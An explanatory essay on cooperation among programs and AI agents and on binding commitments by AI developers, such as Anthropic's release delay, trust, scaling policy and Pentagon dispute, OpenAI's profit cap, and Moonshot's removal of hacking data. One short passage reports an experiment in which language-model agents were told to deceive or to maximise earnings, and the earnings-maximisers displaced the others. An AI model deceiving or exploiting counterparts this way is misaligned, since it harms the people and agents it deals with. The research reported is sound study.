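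Cooperation is fragile when programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Two people might write slightly different versions of the same program, which would then defect against each other, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. A program could instead cooperate whenever it can prove that the other program will. Two such programs cooperate with each other, but it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the behavior of a large neural network.

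In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed that a program run its opponent instead of analysing its text. Suppose a program cooperates outright 5% of the time, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, in a chain that averages 19 simulations. The chain ends when one of them cooperates outright, and every program in the chain then copies that choice. Against this program, one that always defects would meet cooperation only 5% of the time and average a payoff of 1.2, compared with 3 for one that cooperates.

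With three or more players, each simulation can start several others, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solved this problem by coordinating how deep the simulations go. If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can support almost as wide a range of outcomes as Tennenholtz's programs. Without a shared source, they can't support some of those outcomes.

Selection can favor programs that cooperate conditionally. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) simulated populations of eight programs playing a prisoner's dilemma, in which more successful programs became more common. When the programs could read each other fully, every population ended in full cooperation. Defectors could still invade a population of only unconditional cooperators, but no program could do better than the rest in a population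 of programs that defected unless they could prove that the other side would cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues then gave the programs only partial information. In one set of simulations, a program cooperated only if it assigned a probability of at least 80% to the other program being one it would cooperate with under full information. When the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the other program's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection, but when it removed 48%, every population reached full cooperation.

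Better visibility therefore helps cooperation survive here, whereas in Ao and Wu's model it leaves fewer conditional cooperators in the end. The results differ because these programs can withhold cooperation from a defector. The exact threshold matters less, because it depends on which eight programs were in the population and on an unsettled question about the length of certain proofs. If Duclaux and colleagues assumed the wrong answer to that question, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

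Language models can write such programs themselves. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) told some copies of a model to earn as much as possible without deceiving or exploiting anyone, others to use deception where it helped, and others only to earn as much as possible. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the first two types could each form a stable population. In a harder game, where players moved around a grid and could take coins at each other's expense, those told only to earn as much as possible displaced both.

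Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that reciprocity is easier to program in the prisoner's dilemma, where copying the other side's last move works well. The programs read each other's code much less after their first encounter. The models relied increasingly on the other side's past moves, which suggests that repeated dealings can partly replace transparent code.

### When people delegate to agents

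In experiments, delegating to an agent has helped people cooperate, but not by influencing how others respond. Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021), in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, put participants in groups of six and gave each person 40 units of money. Each group had ten rounds to pay 120 units into a common fund, with each member paying 0, 2 or 4 units a round. If a group fell short, its members had a 90% chance of losing everything they had kept.

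Some participants made their own payments. Others chose a ready-made agent or set one up themselves, and could not change it during the game. Cooperation was higher when people delegated, although the benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. Participants committed to their agents before seeing how the others would behave, so one person's agent could not influence how others designed theirs, the way a published contract can. Delegation seems to have helped by holding people to their own plans.

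An agent that nobody can adjust may also be imprecise. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 460 people in groups of four. Each group needed to raise 80 units. People who delegated contributed in more of the rounds. When members could contribute only 0, 2 or 4 units, groups that delegated contributed more overall but were no more likely to reach the target. In the first game they raised an average of 92 units, 12 more than they needed.

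When members could pay any whole number from 0 to 4, 91% of the groups that made their own decisions reached the target, a significantly higher share than among groups that delegated. Delegation also led to more unequal earnings within groups. Commitment prevents people from abandoning the common goal, but also from making small corrections that would help everyone.

People may also exploit agents that they expect to cooperate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* describes experiments in which participants were keen to take advantage of machines and cooperated with them less than with other people. Selfish people in Ao and Wu's model exploit users of the constrained AI in the same way.

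Exploitation is less common when people can talk to the machine and expect to deal with it again. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a chatbot. The cooperation rate was 49% without communication and 84% when they could chat before each game. With communication, people cooperated at least as much with the chatbot as with another person. The chatbot started by cooperating and rarely defected first, but it could defect, unlike Ao and Wu's constrained AI.

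### From single meetings to business relationships

A firm that cares only about profit corresponds to a selfish person in Ao and Wu's model. It would not choose the constrained AI unless others could refuse to deal with the firm, and it would not reward another firm for choosing that AI. If all firms were like this and never met twice, the constraint would be purely a cost, as Hendrycks argued.

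But firms often deal with each other for years. If two selfish firms play this prisoner's dilemma every year and value a dollar next year at 50 cents or more today, they can keep cooperating without a constrained AI, just as owners could keep a pact against sales bonuses. Using a constrained AI could hurt them, because an agent that can only cooperate can't retaliate. The other firm could defect every year and earn 5 while its partner earned nothing. A firm in a lasting relationship would do better with an agent that can't defect first but can respond to defection.

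Repeated business also changes which firms selection favors. In Ao and Wu's model, the extra 3 from mutual cooperation is a feeling that doesn't help anyone survive. Suppose instead that 30% of firms plan to stay in business, and mutual cooperation brings them future orders worth 3. The rest plan to take what they can and leave. Firms make the same choices as before, but the 3 now counts as income. The long-term firms average 1.80 and the short-term firms 1.64, so the long-term firms spread. The constraint therefore doesn't have to eliminate demand for itself if cooperation brings in income.

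Reputation can make a constrained agent unnecessary. If everyone's record revealed their type, conditional cooperators would cooperate only with each other. If they made up 30% of the population, their average payoff would be 1.60, compared with 1 for selfish people. Real reputations are less reliable, because a firm can behave well for years and then cheat when enough money is at stake. A constrained agent might be most useful to a new firm with no record, or for an unusually large deal. Even then, the other side would need assurance that the firm wouldn't switch agents after signing.

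Firms can often choose their partners too. A manufacturer can refuse to buy from suppliers whose agents might lie, so even selfish suppliers may adopt agents that can't. This constraint gives a supplier an advantage only until competing suppliers adopt it as well. But a firm can't refuse to compete with a rival. In the quantity and price markets described earlier, a rival with unconstrained software would go on selling to the same customers.

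## What binding commitments have cost and earned AI companies

Several AI developers have bound themselves in ways their competitors did not. Most of the well-documented cases involve Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The others involve OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Moonshot, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, the numbers needed to run a model.

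| Commitment | What outsiders can see | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude | Nothing until Anthropic disclosed it | Anthropic could have ended it any day |
| Anthropic's charter and trust | The legal documents | Mainly the founders and employees |
| Anthropic's safety policy | The text, but little of what happens inside | Anthropic's board |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | The terms, once the dispute became public | Anthropic |
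| OpenAI's nonprofit control and profit cap | The general structure | OpenAI and its investors, if two state attorneys general don't object |
| Moonshot's removal of hacking material | The finished model, but not its training data | Moonshot in later models, or anyone who retrains this one |

### A delay that rivals could not see

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. In *Decoding Intentions*, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) interpret the delay as a costly signal, a statement or action that others have reason to believe because the sender gives something up to make it or would lose something by backing down. A company can make that sacrifice at the outset, or it can make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. In their reading, Anthropic made its sacrifice over time, by giving up early customers and attention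 that it could not win back later, and so showed that it was willing to avoid the kind of rush that ChatGPT had set off.

Delaying Claude's release was a costly signal that could reveal what Anthropic valued, but it did not restrict what the company did next. Anthropic remained free to release Claude whenever it liked. The delay also could not have made OpenAI more cautious about launching ChatGPT in November 2022, because Anthropic did not explain its decision publicly until March 2023. Like the secret restraint in the price market described earlier, the delay had a direct cost and no strategic effect. It may have helped Anthropic later with employees, customers or officials who wanted a careful developer, but nobody can separate that benefit from the effects of everything else the company did.

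### A charter and a trust

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the public purpose in its charter. Willison (2026) compared versions of the charter and found that the 2021 purpose was to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement," while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. A board could defend almost any decision under either wording.

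Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a firmer restriction. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before first selling shares to the public, describes trustees who have no financial stake in the company and generally elect and remove a majority of its directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that the founders wanted to commit the company to safety while still letting it make profits for investors. They believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales, so they never meant the trust to stop it from competing.

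The founders will also jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This arrangement protects the company's commitments from a hostile buyer who might drop them. But it protects them much less from the founders, so a rival or customer who wants to know whether a promise will last has to judge what the founders want.

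Investors might pay less for a company with these restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some would discount the stock because of the public-benefit duty, and Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* warned that analysts might call the company slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot. Anthropic's last private funding round showed no obvious discount. Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) calculated that investors valued the company at $965 billion, or 20.5 times the annualized revenue it reported in May. Without the trust, they might have paid even more for the same company, or less if they thought its reputation for safety was bringing in customers.

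### A policy that lost its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out which safeguards a model needed at each level of capability. It committed Anthropic to pause training if its models were advancing faster than the company could put those safeguards in place.

A promise to pause could help Anthropic competitively only if other developers responded with restraint of their own. OpenAI copied the general idea in a framework it published three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind did the same in May 2024. But in 2025 OpenAI added a clause that let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Other developers have little reason to hold back if OpenAI can follow the least careful of them.

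In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what others did. TIME reported that under the new policy the company would consider a delay only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company also promised to publish regular reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told the magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to stop while competitors went ahead.

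The earlier models of races support Kaplan's reasoning for a developer that is ahead, but not for one that is behind, which can gain by slowing down. The new policy includes no commitment to slow down when the developer is behind. But if several other developers were close behind the leader, one of them dropping back would give the leader little reason to relax.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that the company had always tried to start a "race to the top" by getting AI companies to compete on safety. But he also argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers now had to improve their models more slowly. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as showing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the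 company told investors its models' capabilities might advance faster than its ability to develop and implement safety measures. The 2023 policy would have required a pause in that situation.

### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic kept its limits on military use under much stronger pressure. Its terms for national-security customers prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans." In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, directed his department to add language allowing any lawful use to its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused two days later.

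Both sides had therefore taken positions that would be embarrassing to abandon, like Schelling's two bargainers who each sign a final offer before reading the other's letter. Anthropic's refusal could have won it better terms only if the department had preferred a restricted Claude to no Claude. The department had other suppliers, and within hours of the deadline OpenAI announced its own agreement, which it said contained similar limits.

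President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later his department ordered it removed from military systems within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In August a federal court in California largely sided with the company. It ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by retaliating against it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law, finding "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk.

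The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This is a problem for any developer that wants to restrict how customers use its model, because the control that lets it keep its promise to the public also gives customers reason to worry that the model won't do what they want.

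On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

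### What the refusal cost and earned

The Pentagon contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, little more than 1% of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz reports for Anthropic's third quarter. The threat to its other business was much larger. Reuters reported in March that Anthropic's executives had told the court the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. They said one partner had already switched to a competing model, costing Anthropic more than $100 million in expected revenue, and that the dispute had disrupted talks worth about $180 million with financial institutions. The executives gave these figures under oath, but they were also asking for urgent relief and had a strong incentive to emphasize the harm.

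The S-1 is less specific. Nolan notes that Anthropic warned that customers might delay or cancel purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes a warning of possible "material revenue losses." *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its position on safety could itself bring closer scrutiny or disproportionate regulation. Companies list risks broadly in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning is weak evidence that the harm has occurred.

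The refusal also won Anthropic some customers. TechCrunch reported estimates from Sensor Tower, an app-tracking firm, that American downloads of Claude's app rose by 37% on February 27 and by 51% the next day, when the number of people deleting ChatGPT's app nearly quadrupled. These changes are large, but they cover only a few days around the deadline, and Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. The effect on hiring is harder to judge. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits, but that is weak evidence that they would change jobs.

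Anthropic's revenue grew quickly throughout the dispute. The company reported annualized revenue of $14 billion in February, shortly before the deadline, and $47 billion in May. Growth then slowed to 45% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to unpopular models, complaints about how long Anthropic kept customers' data, and a strong new model from OpenAI. Another possible cause is a separate dispute in June, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of Anthropic's models and the company temporarily disabled them for everyone.

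None of this shows whether the refusal raised or lowered Anthropic's revenue, because we can't observe what the company would have earned had it accepted the Pentagon's terms. A gain or loss of $3 billion a year, for example, would be less than 5% of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's rate, and impossible to detect in a business whose revenue had more than tripled in three months. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI doesn't isolate the effect of the refusal, since the two companies also differ in their products, prices and customers.

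The cases that attract attention are also a biased sample. People study Anthropic's commitments partly because the company succeeded. A developer that bound itself in the same way and then failed for lack of money would have left much less of a record.

### How OpenAI removed its profit cap

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. It has said it raised about $130 million in donations, far less than it needed to train large models. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take money from investors but limited their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above the limits would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the whole organization.

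The board tested that control in November 2023 by dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal left the board, including Helen Toner, a co-author of *Decoding Intentions*. The board had the legal power to overrule the company's commercial side, but using it would have left the nonprofit in control of a company with almost no staff. Employees could therefore defeat the commitment by threatening to leave, even though its legal terms stayed the same.

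Investors then pressed for a formal change. According to the newsletter Market Memo, they wanted clarity and a way to sell their holdings, which the capped structure could not give them. When the Japanese company SoftBank agreed in 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment, it reserved the right to cut the amount to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. The $20 billion difference is a rough estimate of the funding OpenAI might have lost by keeping the old structure. It is not an estimate of lost profit, because investors receive shares in return for their money.

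OpenAI first planned to end both the nonprofit's control and the cap on investors' returns. It dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. The final arrangement that October removed the cap. The nonprofit received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation and kept the power to appoint the corporation's board. The attorneys general also required the directors to consider only the company's mission in decisions about safety and security.

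OpenAI, its investors and its employees all stood to gain from removing the cap on investors' returns, and they could compensate the nonprofit with shares. The theory of renegotiation predicts that parties will abandon a commitment under these conditions. The parts of the commitment that survived mattered to officials, whom nobody could pay to consent.

Whether the nonprofit got a good price depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, with invented figures, that investors and employees could have received up to $500 billion under the old caps before the nonprofit received anything. If the company is worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old terms, while its 26% stake under the new ones is worth $130 billion. If the company is worth $2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $1.5 trillion under the old terms but has $520 billion under the new ones.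 The new terms are worse for the nonprofit if the company is worth more than about $676 billion. The nonprofit therefore gave up the most if OpenAI is enormously successful, which is the outcome the cap was designed for.

### A model with less knowledge of hacking

Moonshot's commitment limited what its model could do without changing who controlled the company. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to make the model less useful to criminals. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%.

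The difference of 9.5 percentage points is the clearest measure of a direct loss in any of these cases, because it isolates the effect of removing the material. But it measures lost ability rather than lost sales. Some customers test their own systems for weaknesses and would have preferred the more capable version, while others may have been more willing to use a model harder to misuse.

Despite the loss, Moonshot's model led all open-weight models on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis a month after its weights became public on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). It might have led by more, or attracted different users, if Moonshot had left the material in.

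Publishing the weights lets anyone test the commitment by measuring how well the model hacks, and Moonshot can't add the missing knowledge to copies that people have already downloaded. But the commitment is a weak safeguard, because anyone with a copy, including a competitor, can train it on cyberattack material. The removal therefore gives other developers no particular reason to weaken their own models.

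### When companies promise restraint together

If restraint is expensive for one developer and rivals don't follow, the obvious alternative is for all of them to agree to it. On September 12, the day Amodei published his essay, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly supported it. Six days later, four people who paid for chatbots from these companies and Anthropic sued all four. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs want to represent paid subscribers nationwide.

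American antitrust law treats a company that binds itself very differently from companies that bind each other. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company acting alone can generally make less, charge more or delay a product, unless it does so to gain or keep a monopoly. It can even expect its rivals to respond in kind, as the restrained firms in the earlier price markets did. The plaintiffs accept this distinction and don't object to any of the companies slowing down on its own.

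Their case therefore depends on whether the companies agreed to anything. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint must include facts suggesting an agreement, not just similar behavior by competitors. The plaintiffs point to the exchange on September 12 and to a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. These show that people at the companies wanted a joint slowdown, but not that they arranged one. Martin thought, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

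A conditional promise carries more legal risk than an unconditional one. Promising "We will slow down if you do" could solve the developers' prisoner's dilemma, but if a competitor accepts, the two promises closely resemble an agreement. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did carried little antitrust risk, but the company found it too burdensome to keep.

Good intentions may not be enough to defend an agreement between competitors. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to discuss prices with clients until a client had chosen a firm. They argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the law does not let companies defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. An agreement on a shared safety test might be easier to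 defend than one to slow down, since the companies could still compete to pass the test first.

Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The companies could avoid the problem if Congress passed a law requiring every developer to slow down. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking for regulation.
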